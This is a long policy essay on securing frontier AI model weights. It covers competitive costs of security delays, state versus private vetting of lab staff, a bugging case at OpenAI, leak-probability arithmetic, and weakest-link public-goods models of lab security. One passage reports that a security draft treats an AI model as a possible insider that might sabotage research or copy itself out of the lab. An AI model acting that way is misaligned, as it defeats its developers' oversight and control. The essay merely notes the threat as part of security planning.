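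These forecasts are about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, so they don't measure how much ground Anthropic loses to OpenAI or Google. A product launch could slip by several weeks even if the date of a distant milestone barely moved. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

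*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that markets reward security, because rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated all weekend and may have contributed to the rise.

The delay does show that a leading lab will sometimes accept a one-off delay without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz had interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, so this went slightly further than the company had led investors to expect. SL5 would be harder to accept because the lost time would accumulate. A lab that needs 10 percent more time for everything falls another six weeks behind about every 14 months, for as long as it keeps the controls. Amodei evidently doesn't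 want to rely on voluntary restraint either. He called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match, which would also restrict Anthropic's competitors.

### Reasons to pay anyway

Competition also gives labs some reasons to protect themselves, most obviously that a thief can become a competitor. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes how Chinese companies could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones and undercut the lab that built it. It compares this to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the US Justice Department accused in 2020 of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs. Labs therefore have a strong motive to stop thieves who want to sell products based on their models. They have a weaker motive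 to stop thieves who want a model for an army or an intelligence service, which are the thieves SL5 is meant to stop.

Amodei thinks reputation is a stronger force than people assume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers.

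Competition for customers may encourage security less than it encourages other qualities. Forethought argues that competition can encourage safety, but only if customers want it and can tell which labs provide it. Customers can test how a model behaves but can't inspect how a lab protects its model weights, and a successful theft may stay secret for years. Publishing outside audits could make a lab's security easier to judge, although too much detail would help attackers.

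Governments can reward security more directly, through contracts or cost-sharing. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that companies don't yet have enough incentive to act responsibly. He notes that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months, so a company that waits for a clear commercial reason will start too late. For the riskiest models, he proposes government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff, and public funding that would strengthen the labs' finances. He doesn't think this necessarily requires a full Manhattan Project.

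### A single project would have a rival too

A merger would end the race between American labs but not the race with China. According to Amodei, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By the earlier arithmetic, a nine-month lead would last 90 months under a 10 percent handicap, while a three-month lead over a domestic competitor would last 30. A single project would therefore have more time to spend on security if the lead stayed the same.

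Forethought gives reasons why merging the American labs might not leave more time for security. Pooling all their computing power could make the project faster and its lead longer, which would let it slow down later. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow its progress, and China might respond by merging its own projects. Even with a longer lead, a government that had merged the labs to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. Teams inside the project could also still race one another, and a manager who has promised results by a certain date has much the same reason to skip a review as a lab with a competitor close behind.

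Rivalry explains most of the gap for labs with revenue like Anthropic's in 2026, while scale explains much of it for smaller labs. If a government gave every lab a free SL5 facility, that would solve most of the problem for a small lab, which couldn't have paid for the building. The leading labs would still hesitate to move their best work inside, because the first to move would slow down before its rivals did. If the government instead required every lab to move on the same day, the leaders could probably find the money, and only the smaller labs would need a subsidy.

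The spending and the slowdown would also come at different times. Nevo recommends developing the tools for SL5 before anyone has to use them, and points out that having this option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. Labs and governments could therefore spend most of the money now, while the labs still compete at full speed. A lab slows down only when it starts working under the controls, and it will then want to know whether its rivals, at home and in China, are doing the same.

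## Vetting, counterintelligence and the number of insiders

However good a lab's physical and network security, it has to trust some people with its secrets. Aschenbrenner argued that only a state can properly vet those people and punish leakers. Even if that is true, it is a reason to merge labs only if the state couldn't do the same for several labs at once, or if a merged project would trust fewer people with its secrets.

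### What a state can do that a company cannot

An American who wants a security clearance fills in a long form about relatives abroad, debts and foreign contacts, and can go to prison for lying on it. Investigators check the answers against police, immigration and financial records. They also check intelligence agencies' files, which private investigators can't see, and might find there that the applicant's old business partner works for a foreign intelligence service. Officials then judge the case under guidelines that, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, cover foreign influence, preference for a foreign country and financial vulnerability. The government keeps checking for as long as the person holds the clearance.

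The state can also watch a suspect outside work. A company can log what employees do on its own computers but can't tap their home phones. The FBI can, if it persuades a special court that there is probable cause to think the suspect is an agent of a foreign power.

Some of the information that would help a lab most is secret. An intelligence agency might learn from an intercepted call that a foreign service has recruited someone at a lab, but hesitate to warn the lab because doing so could reveal how it intercepted the call. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that labs face states whose capabilities and intelligence no private company can match. He asked the government to set up lasting channels for classified warnings and to help labs with vetting and investigations.

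The practice attacks that Nevo proposes could test people as well as networks. An intelligence officer could pose as an investor, offer researchers generous consulting fees and see who reports the approach. A lab could also hire someone to do this, but that person probably wouldn't know the methods foreign intelligence services currently use.

None of this is foolproof, as the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project showed. A background check mostly covers a person's past, so it works better against someone who already has hidden ties than against someone whom a foreign service threatens after the check. American agencies may also have lost some of their skill at counterintelligence. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China.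 Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House had not set up a counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it had ordered for quantum technology.

### The private substitute

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues tried to get as close to the clearance system as a company can. They sort staff into five sensitivity levels based on their access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. People at the lowest level go through baseline checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. For the top two levels, the lab interviews the employee and people who know them, and verifies the answers. The strictest obligations include intensive monitoring on the most restricted systems and limits on what people may do after leaving the company.

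Two people must authorise critical operations on the models. Only staff at the top level may enter areas holding protected information without an escort, and even they may not be there alone. These areas include every place with access to the isolated network. Taken literally, the escort rule would require a lab to put most of its researchers through its most demanding checks or escort them.

A company also has less legal freedom than a state to vet candidates. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that commissions an outside report on a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy. Just Security cites testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence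 assessment. A federal agency that did the check could keep the findings and tell the lab only whether it recommended access.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. It seems doubtful for the worst cases, because a state that has spent decades preparing false identities can also supply the referees a lab's interviewers will call. The draft suggests that labs may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with the government, or new legislation. A government could offer any of these to several labs.

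Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model as a kind of insider if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. Background checks don't help against this threat, and the draft has no measures specific to it yet.

### What the labs already do

Before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they were hired. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the company has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

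The labs have changed their offices too. OpenAI uses turnstiles and tented spaces to close off some areas. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

The new recruits know how foreign intelligence services work, but they no longer have the legal powers they had in government. A former CIA officer at a lab is a private citizen and cannot search the agency's files.

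In one recent case, a lab and the FBI each did part of the work. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), footage from elsewhere in the office showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room about six times that month, though he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera, so the company installed one, which the FBI says filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. OpenAI said its own models had helped it identify who planted the device. The company fired Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

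Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked on OpenAI's products since July 2025, pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting spoken communications, which carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's, also reports that, according to prosecutors, the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after the flight fell through. The defence replied that this man was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem.

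A judge held Alfozan in October as a flight risk. On 24 November the judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The defence said prosecutors had found nothing new to support the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no grounds to assume their investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

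So it is unclear who the recordings were for, if anyone. If the charge is right, though, an engineer at a company that takes espionage seriously got a microphone into a room he wasn't allowed to use. A microphone mainly threatens insights, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights or source code. The company found the device itself within a few days, but it took prosecutors to investigate who had paid for the airline tickets.

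### The arithmetic of head count

Suppose that $N$ people know a secret and that each of them leaks it in a given year with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is $(1-q)^N$, so the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

The table uses two invented values of $q$, one person in 10,000 and half that.

| People with access | Chance of a leak if $q$ = 0.01% | Chance of a leak if $q$ = 0.005% |
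|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |

When $q$ is this small, the answer depends almost entirely on $N$ times $q$, the expected number of leaks. Halving the number of people therefore helps about as much as halving each person's chance of leaking.

If four labs each give 500 people access to secrets of about equal value, together they have 2,000 insiders and an 18 percent chance of a leak. If they merge and all 2,000 keep their access, the chance is still 18 percent. If the merged project can manage with 500, the chance falls to 5 percent. If the government instead expands the project to 10,000 people, the chance rises to 63 percent, and vetting would have to cut $q$, each insider's chance of leaking, to a fifth of its old value to bring the overall chance back to 18 percent.

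Whether a merger reduces $N$, the number of insiders, probably depends on the job. Each lab needs some people to administer the machines that hold the weights. Four labs might employ 50 each, while one large project might need only 80 in total. If each administrator has a 0.01 percent chance of leaking ($q$), the chance that at least one of them leaks falls from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. A merger doesn't similarly reduce the number of researchers unless the country wants to do less research. For leaks of research insights, $N$ should also include former employees, who take what they remember to their next job.

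In practice, some insiders are more likely to leak than others. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 insiders each have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking, perhaps because of debts or threats to their families, and the rest each have a 0.005 percent chance. The total risk is again about 18 percent, but moving those 20 to less sensitive work would cut it to about 9 percent. Good vetting can therefore reduce risk as much as a very large cut in staff, if it finds the right people, though trained spies will try hard to avoid being identified.

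Nobody knows the value of $q$, because the public hears only about people who get caught. Feith notes that in January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Leon Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages of Google's internal AI material while he was quietly setting up a company in China. Cases like this prove that $q$ isn't zero, but we can't tell from them whether it is closer to one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

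### Compartments

A large project can keep $N$ small for each secret by dividing its staff into compartments, so that people learn only what they need for their own work. If a project of 10,000 people has 20 compartments of 500, each compartment has a 5 percent chance of leaking. The chance of a leak somewhere in the project is still 63 percent, but a thief who recruits one person gets about a twentieth of the secrets.

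Compartments can slow research by keeping someone who has solved a problem from meeting the colleague who is stuck on it. They also do little to protect a secret that everyone needs, such as a training recipe that all 10,000 people use.

Competing labs are already compartments of a sort, since OpenAI's researchers don't normally know Anthropic's unpublished methods. A merger would remove those barriers, and some people favor merging partly because it would let researchers share ideas. Unless the new project put up internal barriers, a single spy could learn the best methods of every former lab. In the four-lab example, the merged project with 2,000 insiders had the same 18 percent chance of a leak as before, but each leak could reveal more.

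The two-person rule also reduces the risk, since a thief needs two willing people. Among 500 people with $q$ at 0.01 percent, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent for at least one. Among 10,000 it is 26 percent, though the two would still have to find each other and work the same shift. The calculation assumes that people become willing independently, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit one employee and ask for an introduction to another. The rule also doesn't protect insights, because one person can repeat an idea alone.

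### What clearance rules would do to foreign researchers

US rules normally limit security clearances to citizens. Just Security cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. The rules would normally exclude a smaller share, because some of these researchers have since become citizens and others always were, but nobody publishes figures for individual labs.

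Anthropic was briefly subject to such rules in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required it to have a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

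Barring foreign nationals may improve security less than it seems to. Suppose that 800 of a lab's 2,000 insiders are foreign nationals and the lab bars them all. With $q$ at 0.01 percent for everyone, the chance of a leak falls from 18 percent to 11 percent, but it returns to 18 percent once the lab has hired 800 citizens to replace them. After that, the ban reduces the risk only if foreign nationals are more likely to leak than their replacements. Some may be, since a hostile government can threaten relatives who still live under its control. But the 800 people the lab barred will remember what they learned, and some may now need a job in another country. China, for example, recruits foreign-trained researchers through state programmes such as Qiming.

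Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality, as some American arms-export rules already allow. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would face questions about foreign travel, business ties and contacts with officials, and the few who can move raw weights would face stricter scrutiny. Some Chinese nationals would still be barred from certain work, such as tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model.

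Rejecting a researcher during vetting would matter more if there were only one project. When there are several labs, a good researcher who fails one lab's checks may find work at another, which keeps their talent in the country but leaves the security risk in the field. With a single project, that researcher would have no other American frontier lab to join, and their best remaining offer may come from a foreign lab.

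### Whether the state has to choose one project

Under current American policy, the government is expected to help several labs. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint practice attacks, help with vetting staff and better security for data centres. Trump also criticised earlier administrations for creating dependence on single vendors, and told agencies to bring in models from several.

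The agencies had to form partnerships, but they may leave out any item on the list, including vetting, and a lab may decline the whole offer. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence, so a lab that quarrels with the government might need a waiver to receive some warnings.

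The 120 days ran out on 3 October, and there is little public evidence of results. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in August the NSA had a key role in a voluntary programme for testing AI models, but its deputy director didn't name the companies taking part. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted on 5 October that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. Later that month the NSA (2026) joined other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents. No agency seems to have announced that it has vetted anyone for a lab.

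If one AI project is easier to secure than many, a shortage of vetting staff is unlikely to be the reason. Several million Americans hold clearances, many of them at defence companies that compete with one another, so another 10,000 people from AI labs would add little to the workload. Background checks are also getting faster. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an official of the agency that runs them, who described using AI for many tiny decisions and then bringing the result to a human.

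Some other kinds of help are harder to extend to more labs than others. The work of watching suspected spies grows with the number of suspects, whoever employs them. An agency can send a warning to five labs almost as easily as to one, although each extra recipient adds a person who might reveal its source. Practice attacks are the hardest to extend, since each lab needs its own.

Hadshar expects that the US government could bring two to five projects to SL4, and perhaps to SL5. The estimate was a reply to a commenter who believed that several projects would be much less secure than one, partly because more projects would mean more people who might leak information or be spies. Hadshar agreed that one project would probably be more secure, but thought it mattered more whether several could each be secure enough.

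Neither Hadshar nor the commenter offered a calculation. Hadshar has the better argument on the number of people, because four labs of 500 have no more insiders than one project of 2,000, except where they duplicate jobs such as guarding the weights. The commenter's doubt is more reasonable for SL5 than for SL4, since SL5 relies more on the government's scarcest experts. The agencies could learn about their own limits by offering the help in the June memorandum to two labs at once and seeing which parts of it the second lab has to wait for.

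## The theory of weakest-link public goods

Because a thief can choose the least secure of several similar labs, each lab's security is partly a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. Economists have modeled how much of such a good people provide when each decides separately and the smallest contribution determines the result. Their work supports part of the argument for a single project. But in the simplest model, people provide too little because they differ from one another, regardless of how many there are.

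### Hirshleifer's island

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined Anarchia, a low-lying island where each family builds the dyke along its own piece of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Everyone therefore gets only as much protection as the lowest dyke provides, and a family that builds higher gains nothing from the extra work.

Hirshleifer compared the weakest-link rule with two others. Under the sum rule, all contributions add up, as when taxes pay for an army. Under the maximum rule, which he called "best shot", only the largest contribution counts. If several batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, the city is safe once one of them hits. Under either of these rules, people are tempted to do little and rely on others. A family on Anarchia can't do that, because neglecting its dyke floods its own house.

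AI security involves all three rules. Preventing the theft of a capability that several labs share follows the minimum rule. Testing the software that every lab uses follows the sum rule, since each hour anyone spends looking for flaws helps. Research on new defences is closer to the maximum rule, because labs can copy the best design and ignore the others.

The same mixture exists inside a single organisation. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* says that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while testing depends on everyone's total effort and some protection comes from one outstanding security architect. A merged project would therefore have its own weak links, but its manager could order people to strengthen them. Anderson's historical example is medieval Venice, where flooding was a constant danger and the merchant families gave their elected doge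 near-dictatorial powers over flood defence.

### What separate labs would choose

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, turned the three rules into a model of computer security. To apply the minimum rule to AI, suppose that several labs are all guarding the same secret. Lab $i$ makes a security effort $x_i$, which costs it $c_i$ per unit. The probability $P$ that no theft succeeds rises with the lowest effort in the field, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the secret stays safe, lab $i$ gains $v_i$. Its expected payoff is

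$$v_i P(\min(x_1,\dots,x_n)) - c_i x_i.$$

A lab never wants to exceed the lowest effort among its rivals, because it would pay more and $P$ would stay the same. It does want to match that effort, up to a point. Raising the minimum slightly is worth $v_i P'(x)$ per unit to the lab and costs it $c_i$, so it will go along with its rivals until

$$v_i P'(x) = c_i.$$

The effort that solves this equation is the lab's personal ceiling.

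There are therefore many Nash equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. If every lab makes an effort of 0.5, and all their ceilings are higher, a lab would waste money by doing more and endanger itself by doing less. The same is true of every common level from zero up to the lowest ceiling. All the labs prefer the highest of these equilibria, whose level is set by the lab with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, $v_i/c_i$.

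As an example, let $P(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$, so each extra unit of effort cuts the chance of theft by 63 percent. Suppose each unit costs every lab 1. A lab's ceiling is then $\ln v_i$, the natural logarithm of what it has at stake, and the chance of theft it will accept is $1/v_i$. Suppose three labs have 100, 50 and 5 at stake, in billions of dollars.

| Lab | At stake | Personal ceiling | Payoff in the best equilibrium | Payoff at the joint optimum |
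|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4.61 | 78.4 | 94.1 |
| B | 50 | 3.91 | 38.4 | 45.1 |
| C | 5 | 1.61 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Together | 155 | | 119.2 | 140.2 |

In the best equilibrium, all three labs stop at C's ceiling, $\ln 5$ or about 1.61, which keeps the secret safe 80 percent of the time. A and B would be willing to do more, but their extra effort would not make the secret any safer.

The joint optimum maximises the labs' combined payoff, $155P(x) - 3x$. It is at $x = \ln(155/3)$, about 3.94, where the secret is safe 98 percent of the time. The labs gain 21 in total, but C is worse off by 1.4, so it won't choose this level voluntarily.

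Under the sum rule, the same labs would do much better. A would make all the effort, stopping at its ceiling of 4.61, while B and C did nothing. The secret would stay safe 99 percent of the time. This is unfair to A, but the lab with the most at stake now determines the level of protection.

A merged company that owned all three labs but still had to guard three separate sites would also choose the joint optimum. If it could move everything to one site and pay for protection once, it would choose an effort of $\ln 155$, about 5.04, and the chance of theft would fall from 1.9 percent to 0.6 percent. In this example, therefore, most of the benefit of a merger comes from removing the lab that cares least, and a little more comes from avoiding duplicate protection.

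### Identical labs

Varian found that, under the minimum rule, systems become less reliable as more contributors join. This finding is often quoted, but he derived it for contributors with different costs. When contributors are identical, he found that the best equilibrium is the joint optimum for any number of them.

When $n$ labs are identical, a selfish lab makes the same calculation as the group. Their combined payoff is $nvP(x) - ncx$, which is $n$ times the payoff of one lab, $vP(x) - cx$, so the same $x$ maximises both. Each lab bears $1/n$ of the total cost of raising the minimum and gets $1/n$ of the total benefit. If the three labs in the example each had 51.7 at stake, for the same total of 155, they would reach 3.94 without a merger, treaty or law, and so would fifty labs with 51.7 each at stake.

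The 80 percent in the example is therefore not evidence that three labs are too many. If another lab like A replaced C, there would still be three labs, and the secret would be safe 98 percent of the time.

The number of labs does matter indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include a laggard. If each lab has a 10 percent chance of being like C, the chance that at least one is like C is 27 percent with three labs and 65 percent with ten. Varian's result for unequal costs works the same way, since the contributor with the highest cost determines the level of the public good, and each new contributor may have a higher cost than the rest.

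### Trust and secrecy

The result for identical labs also assumes that the labs settle on the best of their many equilibria. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, note that experiments have not supported this assumption.

A lab's security effort is only worthwhile if every other lab makes the same effort, so each lab has to trust all the others. *Secure or Insure?*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, shows how quickly this trust can fail as a group grows. If each lab has a 2 percent chance of abandoning security entirely, the chance that at least one does so is 6 percent among three labs and 18 percent among ten. Even a slight rumour that one lab has done so could persuade the others to give up too.

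Cornes and Hartley also tried a version of the rule in which the lowest contribution counts most but the others still count a little. This version has only one equilibrium, so there is no need to assume that people pick the best of several. As the rule approached the pure minimum, the equilibrium for identical contributors approached a level below the best equilibrium under the pure minimum, and that level fell as the group grew. In one of their examples, each person in the best equilibrium spends half their income on the public good, whatever the size of the group. In the limiting equilibrium, each person spends a third in a group of two and an eleventh in a group of ten.

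This happens because, when all contributors are level, one who raises their own share slightly raises the common result by only $1/n$ as much. By the same reasoning, each of our identical labs, with 51.7 at stake, would behave as if effort cost $n$ times its real price. Three labs would then accept a 5.8 percent chance of theft rather than 1.9 percent, and ten labs would accept 19 percent. This reasoning applies to a rule that is very close to the minimum but not identical to it. Real security is probably also only close to the minimum, since a thief sometimes tries a better-guarded lab first.

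The problem gets worse when contributors don't know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, start from two countries that want to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, which will look for them wherever they are least protected. Each country knows its own cost of protection but not the other's. Each holds back somewhat in case the other's costs are high and its own effort is wasted, and each knows the other is holding back for the same reason. Even when both countries' costs come from the same distribution, every equilibrium is inefficient.

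The loss can be large. In one of their examples, protection runs from 0 to 1 and unit costs average one-third, with low costs more common than high ones. Two countries would provide 0.5 on average if they knew each other's costs, but they provide 0.33 when costs are private. Adding a third country, with its cost drawn from the same distribution, lowers the full-knowledge figure to 0.4, and with private costs the best equilibrium is no protection at all.

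Barbieri and Malueg find that the countries can repair the damage completely if they tell each other their exact costs before they choose, and that each has a reason to be truthful. Announcing only whether costs are likely to be high or low isn't enough, because a country would always claim that they are low to encourage the other. This gives AI labs a reason to exchange detailed information about their security costs, which they could do without merging if they kept the details from thieves.

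### Harm to outsiders

The calculation so far counts only the labs' own losses. Suppose outsiders bear nine times as much harm from a theft as the three labs together, or 1,395. The best effort for everybody then maximises $1{,}550P(x) - 3x$, which gives $x = \ln(1550/3)$, about 6.25.

| Who decides, and what they count | Effort | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Labs A, B and C separately | 1.61 | 20% |
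| The three labs jointly, counting their own losses | 3.94 | 1.9% |
| The three labs jointly, counting everyone's losses | 6.25 | 0.19% |
| A merged company with one site, counting its own losses | 5.04 | 0.6% |
| A state project with one site, counting everyone's losses | 7.35 | 0.06% |

Identical labs no longer reach the best outcome for society on their own. Three labs with 51.7 each would still stop at 3.94 and accept a chance of theft ten times the social optimum.

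The number of labs now also affects the best level of protection. Outsiders get the same benefit however many labs there are, but somebody has to pay for protection at every lab. If ten labs each have 51.7 at stake and outsiders still have 1,395, the best chance of theft to accept is 0.5 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for one such lab. So even a government that cares about everyone and can make every lab obey should accept more risk when it has more labs to protect. This is probably the soundest argument for merging in the model, but it weakens as labs share more of the cost.

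### Moving first, standards and subsidies

Varian considers what happens if one lab moves first and the others can see its effort. The others will match it up to their own ceilings, so the leader can safely choose the lowest ceiling in the field, and only the best equilibrium remains. In the example, A would choose 1.61 and the others would follow. Moving first therefore solves the problem of mistrust, but it can't raise C's ceiling. It also requires rivals to observe the leader's effort, which they can rarely do with security.

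Strict liability goes further and makes a lab pay for the harm whenever a theft occurs, however careful it was. Varian shows that this fails under the minimum rule. If A must fully compensate B for any theft, B gets its 50 whether or not the secret is safe, so B stops spending on protection and becomes the weakest link.

He recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only a lab that falls short of it must pay the others' losses. Suppose the standard is the joint optimum of 3.94, and A and B meet it. If C stayed at 1.61, it would face a 20 percent chance of owing them 150, an expected bill of 30, so it prefers to comply. No lab exceeds the standard, because it would gain nothing by doing so. Worse equilibria still exist, but the standard gives each lab an obvious level to expect from the others.

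The threat of damages works only if C can pay them. If a court could take no more than 5 from C, C would do better to make an effort of 2.3 and risk the damages. In this example, C complies only if it could lose about 16, three times what it has at stake in the secret. A small lab may not have that much, so a regulator might need to inspect labs in advance rather than sue them afterwards. A standard of 6.25, which would also protect outsiders, would cost C more than the secret is worth to it, so C would have to leave the frontier or get help.

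The other labs could provide the help. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) reviews work by Richard Cornes, Todd Sandler and Simon Vicary on payments to the weakest contributor. In those models people divide a fixed income between the public good and their own consumption, so a gift of money can lead the recipient to contribute more, and everyone may end up better off. In Varian's model a gift without conditions would not raise C's ceiling, which depends only on C's stake and the price of effort. The payment has to reduce that price or depend on results. If A and B paid 90 percent of C's security costs, its ceiling would rise from 1.61 to 3.91.

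Caparrós and Finus ask which agreements would last if any member could leave. No agreement that raises protection lasts without payments, because the members with the lowest ceilings do better outside it. If members can pay each other, at least one such agreement always lasts and leaves everybody better off. Agreements are easiest to sustain when one member cares far more than the rest and the others care about equally, but there is usually less to gain in that case.

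Under their test, an agreement among all three of our labs fails, but one between only A and C holds. The three-lab agreement fails because C needs at least 1.43 to stay in, while A would lose only 1.07 by leaving and B would lose nothing. A's loss is that small because B and C would still reach 3.31 without it. In the deal between A and C, A pays C at least 1.40 and gains 15.7. All three labs rise to 3.91, so B benefits without paying. B could make a similar deal with C instead, and A and B would each prefer that the other paid. The minimum rule had removed the temptation to rely on others, but it returns when someone has to pay for the subsidy.

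### When the thief picks only one victim

The flood on Anarchia ruins everyone, but in the weakest-target game that Grossklags and colleagues describe, the attacker harms only the least protected player. For example, a spammer who needs a few computers hijacks the ones that are easiest to break into.

In the simplest version of the model, the attack on the weakest player always succeeds. The full model also lets players limit their losses, for example by keeping backups, but a backup can't make stolen weights secret again. Suppose three labs each expect to lose 10 if they are the least protected. If all three spend the same amount on protection, each can avoid the attack by spending slightly more than the others, so spending rises. When it gets close to 10, the least protected lab does better to spend nothing and accept the loss. The other two can then cut their spending to almost nothing,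 and it starts to rise again.

No fixed set of budgets is stable, so the only equilibrium is one in which labs choose their budgets at random. With $n$ labs and an expected loss of $K$, the chance that a lab spends more than $y$ is

$$(1 - y/K)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

With three labs and $K = 10$, the labs spend an average of 6.7 each on protection, or 20 in total, and one of them still loses 10. A planner minimising combined spending and losses would leave one lab undefended and have the others spend a token amount, for a total of about 10. The planner could also set up a honeypot, a decoy system built to attract attackers, and sacrifice that instead.

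In this case, labs spend too much on security in equilibrium because their spending affects only who gets robbed. Each lab gains by diverting the thief to another lab, and it doesn't count the other lab's loss when deciding how much to spend.

In another version, protection can also make the attack fail. All the labs may then protect themselves fully, which stops the thief but can cost more than sacrificing one lab. If full protection costs each of three labs 2, and covering the losses of one sacrificed lab costs 5, the labs will spend a total of 6 to avoid a cost of 5.

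### Which game AI labs are playing

The weakest-target game fits the thief's behaviour but not all of the harm. When someone steals C's weights, C alone suffers the embarrassment and may lose customers to a cheap copy. But A and B lose some of their lead over whoever now has the weights, and the public faces the same danger whichever lab they came from. The minimum rule fits these shared harms better, provided that the labs' models are close to equal in capability, which real ones may not be.

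In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks makes an objection that helps separate the two kinds of harm. A nervous owner on Anarchia could stay dry whatever the neighbour does by building a dyke around all of their own land, including the side facing the neighbour. On a square island with two owners, this takes three side-lengths of dyke instead of two. Brooks finds the same flaw in other favourite examples, such as the claim that wartime convoys moved at the speed of the slowest ship. Convoys left stragglers behind, and the Queen Mary was fast enough to make most of the Atlantic crossing alone.

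A lab's own security works like the inner dyke. It protects the lab's servers and customers from thieves, but it can't stop them from stealing an equivalent model from another lab. Brooks's objection therefore holds for private harm but not for shared harm. A lab far ahead of its rivals would be more like the Queen Mary, since thieves couldn't steal an equivalent model from any of the others.

Most thefts would probably harm the other labs as well as the victim. Suppose that in the simplest weakest-target game, the other labs suffer 80 percent as much as the one that is robbed. Avoiding the theft is then worth only a fifth as much to each lab as it would be if the victim alone suffered, and the three labs' total spending falls from 20 to 4. Competing to avoid being the easiest target therefore gives labs a strong motive to protect themselves only when most of the harm is private to the victim.

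When labs have unequal stakes, the one that cares least limits how much the others spend in both games. If being robbed would cost A, B and C an expected 100, 50 and 5, C will never spend more than 5 on avoiding it, so A and B need only spend slightly more than that to send the thief to C. Each lab acts on the stakes it believes it has. A companion paper, *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008), points out that organisations justify their security spending with different assumptions about possible losses and the likelihood of attack. A lab that underestimates the threat could therefore limit the others' spending as C does, even if it had as much to lose as A.

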